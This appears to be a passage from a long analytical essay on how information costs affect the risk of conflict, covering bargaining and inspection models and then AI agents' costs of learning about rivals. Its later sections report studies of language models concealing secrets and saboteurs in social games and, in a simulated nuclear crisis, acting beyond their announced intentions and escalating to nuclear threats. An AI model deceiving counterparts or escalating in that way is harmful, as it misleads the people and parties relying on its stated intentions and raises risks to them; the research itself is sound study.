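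The finding has several weaknesses as evidence for this explanation. Few states had satellites for most of the period, and those states were unusual. A country able to build satellites may be dangerous to attack for reasons that measures of power and alliances do not capture, and large attacks on such countries are rare in any case. The study measures attacks, not beliefs, so it cannot show that rivals of satellite owners hid less or that the owners made fewer mistakes about them. *States, Satellites, and International Crisis Behavior* (Lewis 2019) found some support for an effect of satellites on conflict but none for an effect on how violent states were once in a crisis.

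Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also shows that a visible army may reveal little about what its government will do. Early and Gartzke wrote their summary for Good Authority during the build-up, when satellite images had forced Russian leaders to acknowledge the troops on the border. They argued that Russia could no longer surprise Ukraine with a conventional invasion, and that the size of the force it would need might make President Putin hesitate. They added that satellites can show what a state is doing but not why, and that Western analysts were still unsure of his motives. Russia then invaded with its forces in full view. According to a 360info article written during the war, people watching the evening news knew more about Russian positions than many heads of state could have learned in earlier centuries.

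One war does not refute a finding about average risk, and the warning helped Ukraine's supporters prepare their response. But the war fits the models in one respect, because observation removes uncertainty about a rival's preparations but not about its intentions. A rival can also turn to methods that are harder to see. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, it used soldiers without insignia and other irregular tactics, which at first gave it an element of surprise that a large army could not have achieved.

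## Whether cheaper or better information makes conflict less likely

Some of the earlier models suggest that conflict may not decline steadily as rivals learn more about one another, despite the apparent success of satellites. When a receiver could secretly test its own strength, the risk of war was highest at moderate learning costs. In the inspection game, lowering the cost of inspection did reduce undetected arming, but only because the rival armed less often.

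The expectation that cheaper or better information makes conflict less likely needs testing in two situations. In the first, information becomes cheaper, but agents still choose how much of it to get. In the second, better information arrives without agents choosing to get it, as when both sides learn something about their armies from a skirmish.

### Nearly free information

*Learning before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2022) examines falling information costs in a model of a sale. The buyer does not know what an object is worth to them, but can secretly acquire any information about this value, vague or precise, at a cost that rises with how informative it is. The seller, who has no use for the object and cannot see what the buyer has learned, then names a single price.

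Suppose the value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. If the buyer cannot learn, the seller charges the average value, 0.5, and the buyer accepts. If the buyer learns the exact value for free, the seller still charges 0.5, but half of all buyers refuse. Ravid and colleagues proved that the outcome is quite different when learning has even a tiny cost. As that cost approaches zero, the price approaches 0.715 and fewer than three buyers in ten accept.

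| Buyer's information | Price | Chance of a sale | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | 0.5 | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Nearly free | 0.715 | 28.5% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Free, and the buyer learns everything | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 |

If the buyer learns about the object's value, the seller must be choosing its price at random. Suppose instead that the buyer could predict the price. It would then want to know only whether the object was worth more or less than that, since further detail would add cost without changing its decision. It would end up with either a low or a high estimate of the value, and the seller would do best to charge exactly one of those two amounts. The learning would not be worth its cost in either case, because the buyer would always buy at the lower price and would gain nothing by buying at the higher one.

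A seller randomises over prices only if they all earn the same on average, so the price multiplied by the chance of a sale must be constant. In the example this constant approaches 0.204. A seller that cut its price from 0.715 to 0.5 would sell 41% of the time and earn no more than before. If the buyer knew its value exactly, the seller would make the same cut, because it would sell 50% of the time and earn 0.25. The price stays high because the buyer knows too little to make a cut profitable. Yet the buyer has no reason to learn more, because the price will almost certainly be close to 0.715 and it already knows whether its value is above or below that.

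The same bad outcome is also possible when learning is free, but so are many outcomes that are better for both sides. Any positive cost, however small, rules out the better ones. The theorem requires that additional information always has a positive marginal cost and that the distribution of values is well behaved. It does not depend on a particular cost formula, and it holds when the cost is proportional to mutual information.

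### From sales to wars

The result applies to a crisis in which the receiver is unsure how much a war would cost it. The receiver is buying peace, and the price is what the proposer keeps beyond its own war payoff. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning, and war costs the proposer almost nothing and the receiver anywhere from 0 to 0.4 of the prize. A receiver that cannot learn its costs is offered 0.3 of the prize and accepts. A receiver that knows its costs exactly gets the same offer and fights half the time. As the cost of information approaches zero, the offer approaches 0.214 and the risk of war approaches 71.5%.

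The model by Gibilisco and colleagues has no such gap between free and nearly free information, because a receiver that learns anything learns everything. The gap appears when the receiver can choose to learn only part. Ravid and colleagues conclude that having information can be much better than having easy access to it. By the same reasoning, a state that knows its costs of fighting from a recent war may get a better offer than one that could easily work them out.

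Secrecy also contributes to the risk of war. In earlier work by Roesler and Szentes, the seller sees what kind of information the buyer has gathered before setting the price. The best information for the buyer is then the same kind it gathers when learning is secret and nearly free. But because the seller can see it, the seller can charge the lowest of the prices that earn it 0.204, which every buyer accepts. In the crisis, the same information would guarantee peace if the proposer could see how the receiver had learned, but would carry a 71.5% risk of war if it could not.

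The theorem does not apply if the receiver is unsure of its own strength, because whatever makes war better for the receiver makes it worse for the proposer. The argument for random offers still holds, since a predictable offer would again leave the receiver with nothing to gain from learning. But the 71.5% figure depends on the seller getting the same payoff from every failed sale, however much the object was worth to the buyer.

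The closest results for a fact that matters to both sides come from Dang's work on trade. In *Bargaining with endogenous information*, Dang (2008) found that the two sides' payoffs do not rise steadily as information gets cheaper, which fits the earlier example of an asset that went unsold at moderate information costs. Dang also found that when learning is secret and cheap, trade takes place only if somebody pays to learn, so making information cheap does not stop the sides from wasting resources on it.

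### Checking and understanding an offer

Cheap information helps an agent much more if the agent can use it after hearing the offer. In the model by Chatterjee and colleagues, the seller knows whether an object is worth a lot or a little to the buyer. Once the seller has named a price, the buyer can pay for a test that either confirms the high value or reveals nothing. As the cost of the test approaches zero, the buyer gets the entire benefit of the sale, provided the buyer draws reasonable conclusions from unexpected offers. The buyer never uses the test, so the possibility of a check is enough to restrain the seller.

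This encouraging limit assumes that the object is worth nothing to the seller, whatever its quality. Military strength is different, because a strong state that makes a demand can also expect more from fighting if the other side refuses. The result fits better when the uncertain fact matters only to the side that receives the offer, such as whether a promised concession would be useful to it.

Offers can themselves be hard to understand. Ravid (2020), in *Ultimatum Bargaining with Rational Inattention*, studied a buyer who must attend to both a product's quality and the seller's offer, at a cost proportional to mutual information. Being ready to notice an offer that never comes adds nothing to this cost, so many outcomes are possible, including efficient ones. But if the buyer must allow for a small chance of unexpected offers, none of the efficient outcomes remains possible. There is then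 no trade when the cost of attention is high, and a single equilibrium with trade when it is low. The buyer overpays for poor products and underpays for good ones, but still gains overall.

In *Bargaining with Rational Inattention*, Ravid (2018) found that delays in bargaining disappear as the cost of attention vanishes. Lowering that cost therefore helps in this case, but it does not follow that a mediator should simply announce the facts. In a version with repeated offers, revealing the product's quality to the buyer makes the buyer worse off and reduces overall efficiency.

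Better observation has a simpler benefit when one side makes a claim by taking something. A state may occupy part of a disputed territory, and its rival must judge how much it has taken. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, the rival must sometimes resist such claims even if each side knows exactly what the other wants. If the rival never resisted, the claimant would take more, knowing that the rival might not notice. Resistance becomes less likely as observation improves. This finding doesn't depend on hidden information about strength or costs, so it applies directly to conflicts in which resistance destroys resources.

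The benefit is less certain if the other side chooses the quality of what it offers. Fabbri (2025), in *Attention Holdup*, modelled a producer that chooses a product's quality and a consumer that must spend effort to learn about it. In equilibrium, the producer randomises between a worthless product and one worth more than its price. As learning takes less effort, the good product gets better, but a well-informed consumer finds it harder to commit to refusing a mediocre one. The consumer therefore has to buy less often to keep the producer from cutting quality. A state that pays a rival to dismantle its weapons could face a similar difficulty. In the inspection game, by contrast, getting caught hurt the rival, so the observer did not have to deter cheating by refusing deals.

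### When the rival may act first

*Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) adds to the sequential sampling problem the risk that a rival acts while an agent is still learning. If evidence is the only cost, a single agent learns until it is certain in the limit as that cost approaches zero. With two competing agents, the risk that the other acts first remains even when evidence is free. Cheaper evidence makes them willing to start learning from a wider range of initial beliefs, but not from all of them.

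Cheaper evidence can make the agents act sooner. At some point in the model, each agent randomises between acting and continuing to learn, so the two must be equally attractive. A lower cost of evidence makes continuing more attractive, so the two stay equal only if continuing also becomes more dangerous. In equilibrium this happens because the agents act at a higher rate, which raises the risk of being too late. Similarly, a government that fears a first strike could have excellent intelligence available but no time to use it.

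### What holds whatever the cost of learning

These models reach different conclusions partly because they differ in who learns, what they learn and when. Denti and Ravid looked for conclusions that do not depend on these details. They assume that players can gather information as selectively as they like, that more information always costs more, and that players learn in secret before acting simultaneously.

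They found that costly learning can produce any pattern of behaviour that meets two conditions. Each player's action must be the best one given what it has learned, and no player may hold two different beliefs for which the same action would be best, because it could have saved resources by not learning to tell the two situations apart. The second condition rules out very little, because for all but special combinations of payoffs, any behaviour that could arise with free information could also arise, at least approximately, with costly information.

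The difference is in the players' payoffs. An agent's payoff, net of the cost of learning, can be anywhere from what it could get with no information to just below what it would get if its information were free. For example, an agent that faces a strong rival 30% of the time and always makes the right offer earns 0.61 before the cost of learning, and could have earned 0.55 without learning. An observer who sees only the offers cannot tell whether the cost of learning took all of the extra 0.06 or almost none of it.

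Easy learning also does not always lead to peace in games that have more than one equilibrium under full information. Suppose each of two governments wants to mobilise only if the other does. Even if they know all the relevant facts, both peace and mutual mobilisation are equilibria. Denti and Ravid's results imply that, for most payoffs, either could be the outcome as learning costs vanish, depending on how the governments learn. These results are not meant for games in which one side responds to the other's offer, so they do not contradict the much sharper predictions about bargaining.

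### News that changes demands

Now suppose the information simply arrives. Fey considers a proposer that does not know its chance of winning a war, though its rival does. The proposer thinks any probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Before making its demand, it fights a skirmish, which it has the same chance of winning as the war. The skirmish does not change either side's strength.

If war costs each side 0.1 of the prize, Fey's formulas give these results.

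| News | Share the proposer demands | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| No skirmish | 0.90 | 80% |
| The proposer wins the skirmish | 0.92 | 67% |
| The proposer loses the skirmish | 0.70 | 84% |

Either result leaves the proposer less uncertain, reducing the variance of its belief by a third, but the risk of war rises if the proposer loses. It lowers its demand after a loss, but the loss also means that the rival is probably strong, and strong rivals will refuse even the lower demand. The proposer could lower its demand further, but it would give more to every rival that would have settled anyway. Because war does so little damage here, it prefers to take the risk.

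William Reed had found that less uncertainty makes war less likely if the proposer's average estimate stays the same. Fey points out that new information usually changes the average too, so a proposer that becomes better informed also reconsiders its demands. In his model, bad news raises the risk of war whenever the two sides' combined war costs are below a quarter of the prize. If the costs are above three quarters, good news can raise the risk instead, because the proposer demands too much.

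These comparisons concern the risk after a particular piece of news. Averaged over both results, the skirmish in the example still lowers the risk, from 80% to 76%. But Fey's formulas imply that a skirmish can also raise the average risk. If war costs each side 0.475, the risk is 5% without a skirmish. With one, it falls to zero after a loss and rises to 18% after a win, for an average of 9%.

More evidence does not always reduce the risk of war. For any finite number of skirmishes, there are war costs at which the proposer is more likely than not to receive news that raises the risk. With five skirmishes, the chance of such news is at least one in six if the combined costs are below about 0.12. At costs that low, however, the risk without any news is already above 88%, so it cannot rise much. The risk falls to zero as the number of skirmishes grows without limit. Letting the proposer also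 make an offer before the skirmish changes nothing, because every rival refuses the early offer.

### Knowing what one stands to gain

Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about a confrontation in which neither side makes offers. Two sides escalate until one gives way or a disaster outside their control occurs. A side that gives way gets 1, and its opponent gets 1 plus whatever it gains from prevailing. If disaster comes first, both get nothing. Each side has a private estimate of its own gain, unrelated to the other's.

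If neither side has any information beyond the average gain, b, the chance of peace is easy to work out. Over a short time in which disaster has probability h, a side that holds on risks losing 1. It is willing to do so only if its opponent gives way with probability h/b, which makes up for the risk. With two sides, a concession is 2/b times as likely as disaster, so the chance that a concession comes first is

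chance of peace = 2/(2 + b).

When each side's gain is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, b is 0.5 and the chance of peace is 80%. That chance rises to 87% if both sides know their own gains exactly. If the gains range from 0 to 10, the same knowledge raises the chance of peace from 29% to 53%.

Better information makes the sides' estimates of what they would gain by prevailing more varied. A side that finds it has little to gain gives way sooner, and one that finds it has a lot to gain holds on longer. Because the confrontation ends when either side gives way, the earlier concessions shorten it more than the longer resistance extends it. Sorokin and Winter show that this remains true after both sides have adjusted to each other's new behaviour. On average, each side is prepared to run as much risk as before, but the two run less risk before one concedes. Both sides also expect to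 do better, partly because the side with more to gain prevails.

Raising the stakes makes peace less likely. In one example, when the average gain rises from one half to two thirds, the chance of peace falls from 87% to 81%, even though both sides know their gains exactly. Reducing the danger at each step of escalation has no effect, because the sides respond by escalating further.

If only one side becomes better informed, the effect depends on how well informed each side was to begin with. If they were equally informed, a small enough improvement on one side still makes peace more likely, by half as much as the same improvement on both. But if one side knows its gain exactly and the other's estimate is almost always close to the average, the poorly informed side gives way almost at once against most opponents, and peace is more than 99.99% likely. Learning more sometimes gives that side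 reason to hold out, so even a tiny improvement can make peace less likely, and full knowledge would bring the chance of peace back down to 87%.

The contrast with crisis bargaining comes from how a confrontation ends. In bargaining, the proposer has to find an offer that the receiver will accept, which is harder to do with a single offer when the receiver might know its own strength or costs. A contest of escalation ends as soon as one side concedes, so greater variety between the sides makes conflict less likely. In Fey's model, the new information also changes what the proposer demands, whereas the sides in a contest of escalation make no demands.

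Sorokin and Winter limit their result to each side's knowledge of its own gain. It does not cover knowledge of the rival or of facts that affect both sides. In their model, the sides do not choose what information they receive. The result also depends on selecting one of several equilibria by assuming that each side has a vanishingly small chance of being a type that never gives way. A government that studies what a disputed territory is worth to it might therefore reduce the risk of conflict, but the model does not show that studying its rival's army would do the same.

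### Evidence from past wars

The historical evidence is thin. Tchaouchev's 2025 work links uncertainty about early cannon to conflict, and Fey describes two tests with modern data. Kaplow and Gartzke built a measure of military uncertainty and found preliminary evidence that less uncertainty leads to less conflict. Ramsay, using data on battles within wars, found little evidence that battles help end wars by revealing information. Fey does not find the disagreement surprising. If news makes peace more likely in some situations and less likely in others, studies of the average effect may find nothing, or find different effects in different samples.

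Correlations between knowledge and war are also hard to interpret when states choose how much to learn. In the low-uncertainty example of secret learning, receivers learn less often at a cost of 0.04 than at 0.025, and more crises end in war. A researcher who compared the two groups of crises would conclude that ignorance leads to war. But at the higher cost, only receivers that have learned their strength ever fight, so a comparison of individual receivers within that group would link war to knowledge instead. Both correlations hold in the model, but neither shows what would happen if learning became cheaper.

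States also have more reason to investigate when a dispute is dangerous. The agent that had to judge whether a threat was a bluff gathered information only when the stakes were high enough to justify the cost. If governments behave similarly, the best-informed will often be those in the most serious disputes, and good intelligence will appear alongside conflict even if it prevents some wars. A border may be both peaceful and poorly understood because neither side expects to fight over it.

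A better test would use a change in uncertainty that the rivals did not choose. Artillery comes closer to this than most cases, because every ruler in the fifteenth century faced a new weapon whose power nobody yet knew. But cannon also shifted power between rivals, which can make them fight even when they agree about all the facts, so some of the wars may have come from that shift.

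## Which information costs fall as AI agents become more capable

The claim that sufficiently rational agents never fight depends on the premise that they can learn the relevant facts at negligible cost. Its defenders can argue that AI agents will come closer to this as they improve, because reading, calculating and planning keep getting easier. But an agent also needs evidence about its rival. To learn whether a rival has secretly built enough drones to win a war, it must obtain pictures, records or an informant, work out what the evidence implies, see through any attempt to hide the drones, and finish before the rival acts. Greater capability affects these costs of access, processing, concealment and delay differently, and the effects depend heavily on whether the rival has become more capable too.

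### Access, processing, concealment and delay

Access costs are the costs of obtaining data, including the risk of getting caught. A more capable agent can break into better-defended computers. It can also infer more from public data, such as shipping records, so it needs to steal fewer secrets. If the rival's agents improve too, the rival can defend its computers better and work out which public records reveal its secrets, so the advantage may disappear.

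Some access costs hardly depend on capability. A satellite has to be overhead to take a picture, and nobody can look up how well an untested weapon works. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that a war between AI systems and humans would be unprecedented and fought with new kinds of weapons, which would make it hard for the two sides to agree on their chances. Two AI systems would have the same difficulty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers build and test today's systems in isolation, which leaves few records of how they behave toward one another.

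*The Cost of Knowing* (2026) proposes a competitive test for language models in which each check uses up resources and leaks information to the rival. A rational agent checks only if the expected gain exceeds the combined loss. The loss from the leak may grow with the rival's capability, since a more capable rival can infer more from the same information.

Processing cost is the cost of turning data into an answer. When the question is about physical facts, an agent benefits from its own improvement regardless of what its rival does. Counting drones in a photograph takes no more computation when their owner becomes more intelligent, although predicting the owner's decisions may well take more. *CaRT* (2025), a method for teaching language-model agents when to stop gathering information, covers both getting answers from an outside source and thinking for longer about information the agent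 already has. Cheaper computation directly lowers the cost of thinking for longer.

Concealment is the extra information cost that a rival imposes by hiding, by jamming or by planting false evidence. If only the observer becomes more capable, it will see through more of this concealment. If both sides become more capable, there is no general reason to expect the observer to gain an advantage. The rival can hide things where the observer is least likely to look, but it must avoid leaving a trace in any of the sources that the observer can combine.

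He, Zhou and Sap (2026) provide a little evidence on hiding information in *SocialGym*, where ten language models played 22 social games against one another. In two of the games, players who share a secret have to talk about it without giving it away. Models that scored higher on a test of tracking what the people in a conversation know also kept these secrets better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.91. Correlations with tests of general knowledge and reasoning were much lower, between 0.34 and 0.51.

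Hiding and detecting were also separate skills in a game where hidden saboteurs try to join missions. GPT-5-mini was the best model at keeping saboteurs out but only average as a saboteur. One small model was average as a saboteur and the worst at playing against them. The results cover only ten models, all well behind the current frontier, so they are weak evidence about which skill will improve faster.

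The last cost is delay. Suppose an agent needs ten days to find out whether a rival is preparing an attack, nine of them waiting for satellites and one analysing the pictures. The rival needs twenty days, eighteen to plan the attack and two to move its forces, so the agent has ten days to spare. If the agent alone thought ten times faster, it would gain less than a day. If both sides did, the agent would need 9.1 days and the rival 3.8, so the attack would come before the agent found out about it.

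*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out the best policy for an agent that can search for a fact itself or pay a fee to ask a person who may not be available at once. If the fee is small, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits. Similarly, an observer could reanalyse old pictures while waiting for new ones, though this helps only if the old pictures contain the answer.

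### The price of computation

Of the four costs, only processing has good data on its trend. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the price of achieving a given test score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculates the price of running a model on a test by multiplying the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model needed by the price per token, and bases its estimates on models that improved on earlier ones in either price or accuracy.

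| Test | Price falls each year by a factor of | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS Mock AIME) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The interval for software engineering is so wide that the price may not have fallen at all. The research organisation Epoch AI had earlier estimated that token prices fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year for a given level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to newer models using more tokens per question, which the price per token doesn't reflect. They also found large differences by level of performance. On the science questions, the price fell about 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

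Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and stronger competition between sellers. After allowing for these, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a threefold fall each year to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this estimate as much weight as its three other measures of efficiency combined. It also cites a finding that efficiency rose nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and that all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. If that pattern continues, costs will fall more slowly for a rival with little computing power than for one with a great deal.

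Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both trends can hold. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the better score costs ten times as much. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on a set of abstract puzzles. On the science questions, roughly half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending.

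Which trend matters depends on what an agent needs to know about its rival. Some questions, such as how many vehicles a photograph shows, stay equally hard over time. If the cost of processing information for these questions tracks the price of reaching a fixed test score, and that price keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, processing will become ten times cheaper in 12 to 17 months. Other questions, such as how the rival would respond to an ultimatum after thinking hard about it, get harder as the rival becomes more capable. An agent that needs the newest model to answer them may face rising costs. Nobody has measured the price of intelligence analysis itself, so test prices are only a rough guide for either kind of question.

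### The case that errors would become negligible

The case for optimism is that computation is inexpensive relative to the stakes. In a dispute over a billion dollars, the agent that didn't know whether its rival was strong or weak should have been willing to pay up to $60 million to find out. That would buy 20,000 runs at $3,000 each, and the price of a given level of performance is falling. If computation were the only obstacle, an agent would rarely lack the money to work out the answer to a question this important.

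Lower information costs would also correct the neglect of unlikely possibilities. With a mutual-information cost, stakes of 1 and κ at 0.5, an agent gathers no information if it is more than 88% sure. If κ falls to 0.05, it gathers information unless it is more than 99.9999998% sure, a level of confidence about a rival that very few governments have ever been justified in holding.

Some evidence suggests that more capable agents handle private information better. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had language models bargain over supply contracts when one side did not know the other's type. It compared them with perfectly rational bargainers, who would agree within two rounds whenever a deal could benefit both. More capable models captured more of the available gains and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off than no deal. The agents could learn about each other only by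 bargaining, so the study tested how well they used information but not how much of it they would buy.

### What a tenfold fall in cost would do

How far errors fall depends on the kind of cost, as it did for the agent judging whether a threat was a bluff. In the table, that agent starts with an error rate of 12% under both cost forms. For the inspection game, the table uses the earlier example in which inspecting costs 5% of the loss it could prevent, and it counts undetected secret arming.

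| Situation | Errors at the original cost | Cost falls tenfold | Cost falls tenfold, but the rival's concealment offsets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffing rival, mutual-information cost | 12% | 2 in a billion | 12% |
| Bluffing rival, sequential sampling | 12% | 1% | 12% |
| Inspection game, concealment makes looking ten times as expensive | 4% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Inspection game, concealment makes a look a tenth as likely to succeed | 4% | 0.4% | 90% |

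In the first three rows, errors depend on the ratio of cost to stakes, so concealment that raises the cost tenfold cancels the gain. If concealment raises it only fivefold, the cost is half its original level, and the error rates are 1.8%, 5.6% and 2%.

A tenfold gain may be easier to cancel than it sounds. The cost of sampling rises with the inverse square of the difference the agent is looking for. If the noise in each observation stays the same, a rival can therefore raise that cost tenfold by reducing the apparent difference between its preparations and ordinary activity to about a third of what it was.

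The last row differs because the observer gets only one look, and concealment makes that look less reliable instead of more expensive. The chance of detection drops to 10%, below the 20% needed to deter arming, so the rival always arms and the observer misses it 90% of the time.

As with the camouflage in the earlier example, a rival gains nothing from concealment that leaves the chance of detection above 20%. A rival that cannot get below that level does better to save its resources, so two improving agents won't necessarily race to hide and detect.

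Even a large fall in errors would not guarantee fewer wars. In the low-uncertainty example in which a receiver secretly tests its own strength, reducing the learning cost from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the risk of war from zero to 25%.

### Predicting a rival that thinks

A more capable rival may be harder to understand, which would raise information costs even if it hides nothing. The table leaves this out because it assumes that the rival can affect costs only by hiding. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) dispute the view that capable agents would always avoid costly conflict, which they define as an outcome that every agent involved likes less than some alternative. By this definition, the war that an agent risks when information is too costly still counts as costly conflict. One of their concerns is that an agent may have to run long simulations of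 its rival to find out what the rival would do.

A decision can be hard to predict when it comes out of a long calculation. Sometimes an outsider can use a shortcut. For example, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 is half of 1,000 times 1,001. For many calculations nobody knows a shortcut, and the only way to get the answer is to do all the work. If a rival spends a million dollars on computation to decide whether to fight, an exact prediction may also cost about a million dollars. Cheaper computation does not lower this cost if the rival uses the savings to compute for longer.

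Prediction can still be worthwhile, because a rational rival will not spend more on a decision than the decision is worth to it. Suppose the rival spends 1% of the prize on thinking. If its reasoning always leads to the same decision, the agent can learn what it wants to know from one full simulation, which also costs 1% of the prize. In the example of the strong or weak rival, that information was worth 6% of the prize, so the agent should run the simulation.

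The cost is much higher if the rival's reasoning can lead to different decisions from one run to the next, as language models' reasoning often does. To estimate a 30% chance of fighting with a standard error of three percentage points, the agent needs 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.03², or about 233 simulations. At 1% of the prize each, they would cost more than twice the value of the prize, so the agent would have to settle for a rough estimate from a few runs.

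Even an exact probability may be of no use when the rival randomises deliberately. The observer in the inspection game already knows how often its rival arms, so it could learn more from a simulation only if the simulation also reproduced the rival's random numbers.

A further problem arises if the rival's decision depends on what it expects the agent to do. A faithful simulation of the rival would then include the rival's simulation of the agent, which would include the agent's simulation of the rival, and so on. If both try to simulate each other completely, neither will ever finish. At least one has to stop at some depth and guess. More computing power lets it simulate more levels before guessing, but it still has to guess.

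Computational limits are a better reason to expect lasting uncertainty about a rival's intentions than about its strength. An agent might estimate a rival's chance of winning a war from its factories and forces without reproducing its battle plans, just as anyone can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to predict a single move. An agent also needs to predict only what would change its own decision, such as whether the rival would accept 0.3 of the prize. And a resolved rival gains if others foresee that it will fight, and can make itself easier to predict by choosing simpler ways of deciding.

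Without a copy of a rival or its source code, an agent has to simulate its own idea of the rival. More computation only works out the consequences of that idea more exactly.

### Rivals that change faster

Capable rivals may also change more quickly. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to keep growing, sometimes in sudden jumps, and says AI systems may be able to improve themselves. Hammond and colleagues warn that systems that adapt to one another can produce feedback loops and become unpredictable. When one agent adjusts to its rival, the rival has a reason to adjust in turn, so what each has learned about the other goes out of date.

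Whether lower information costs make up for larger changes in the rival depends on the form they take. If the variance of those changes rises tenfold, an agent with a fixed capacity of one bit per period would need only about 2.5 bits per period to stay as accurate. An agent whose capacity had also risen tenfold, to 10 bits, would be much more accurate than before.

Noisy readings are less forgiving. Suppose the rival's strength drifts with variance σ² each period and the agent takes n readings per period, each with an error variance of τ². If one period's readings add only a little to what the agent knows, they reduce its error variance V by about nV²/τ², while the drift adds σ². The two balance when

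V = στ/√n.

If readings become ten times cheaper and the agent spends as much as before, n rises tenfold and V falls to 32% of its original value. If the variance of the rival's changes also rises tenfold, V returns to its original value. So a faster rival may cancel the benefit of cheaper observation for an agent that depends on repeated noisy observations, even if the rival does not try to hide.

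### How AI agents behave when information has a price

The argument so far has assumed that AI agents would choose sensibly how much to learn. Researchers have begun to test this with language models, mostly on tasks that involve no rival. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) reduced the reward for a correct answer each time an agent checked something first. In their simplest task, one of several boxes contains a prize, and each check multiplies the reward by a discount factor. With two boxes and a factor of 0.9, one check shows which box holds the prize, so the agent should check unless it is already more than 90% sure. Qwen3-8B, a small model, could follow the best policy when it was given the probabilities.

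In two more realistic tasks, the agent had to judge the probabilities itself. In one, it could answer an obscure factual question from memory or accept a penalty to look up a document. In the other, it had to write code to read a data file, and could test its guesses about the file's format or act on them. Ding and colleagues found that agents did not behave optimally on these tasks, whether they relied on instructions alone or had also trained by trial and error.

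Poor calibration was part of the problem. On the factual questions, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 62 percentage points. A statistical correction based on past answers reduced the gap to 3 points, and agents made better decisions when Ding and colleagues gave them estimated probabilities. So these agents could reason about costs but misjudged how likely they were to be right. Such a correction would be harder in a crisis, because it requires many past cases and an agent may have faced a given rival only a few times.

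Other agents fail to act on what they correctly suspect. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents using search tools seldom stop because of their own judgments of the results. When the researchers told agents their step limit, the agents kept going until they reached it. When allowed to answer without evidence, Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, regardless of what it had found. Even when the agents could see their own verdicts and a running count of useless results at every step, the count did not determine when they stopped.

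Training may help agents judge how much information to gather. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) includes a task in which an agent pays to inspect options before choosing one. In one pair of runs, the untrained and trained versions of a model both found the best option, worth 93.29, early on. The untrained version still inspected all 14 options, at a cost of 134, and lost 40.71. The trained version stopped after eight inspections costing 27 and kept 66.29. The other six inspections would have cost 107, more than the best option was worth. In another task, the untrained version made the opposite mistake by spending before it had studied all the items, and later could not afford the most valuable one. These are single runs chosen as illustrations, so they show what kinds of error occur but not how often.

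To stop at the right time, an agent must also know which information matters. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent must ask a person for facts missing from its records. A solver calculates exactly how much each fact could change the best decision, so the benchmark can distinguish useful questions from merely relevant ones. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) argues that when tools differ in price, an agent cannot decide when to stop by ranking them by relevance, because it must compare the value each would add with its price.

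People also misjudge how much information to gather. In the experiment in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025), people judging candidates bought 2.3 pieces of information on average. An ideal reasoner would always have bought at least three, but they bought fewer than that 54% of the time, even though the information was cheap. An AI agent that searched for too long would be wrong less often than these people but would waste more on gathering information. In a crisis where delay is dangerous, it might also reach its conclusion too late.

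Much of the evidence on AI agents comes from small models, and larger ones may already do better. For now, though, an AI agent's mistaken belief is weak evidence that the truth was too costly to learn, because the agent may have stopped looking for information at the wrong point.

### Predicting an opponent in a simulated crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the closest test of how well AI agents understand a rival in a crisis. Three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Payne scored the actions on an escalation scale on which nuclear threats start at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons starts at 450 and all-out nuclear war scores 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their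 scores.

| Model | Average error in points | Predictions within 50 points | Predictions at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

Payne attributes the average errors to games without a deadline in one place and to the whole tournament in another, so it is unclear which games they cover. Two of the models erred in a consistent direction. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by 43 points on average, while Gemini overestimated it by 55.

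The most damaging errors came when a rival's behaviour changed. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, where its actions averaged 78 points, but averaged 200 in games with one. In one game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of unfulfilled threats just before a devastating attack.

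Each model in these games could see its opponent's announcements and actions from the last five turns, and any major deceptions from earlier turns, without giving up anything in the game. Yet the models did not always use this record well. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones went further than it had announced. According to Payne, its opponents failed to adapt even though they could see the pattern.

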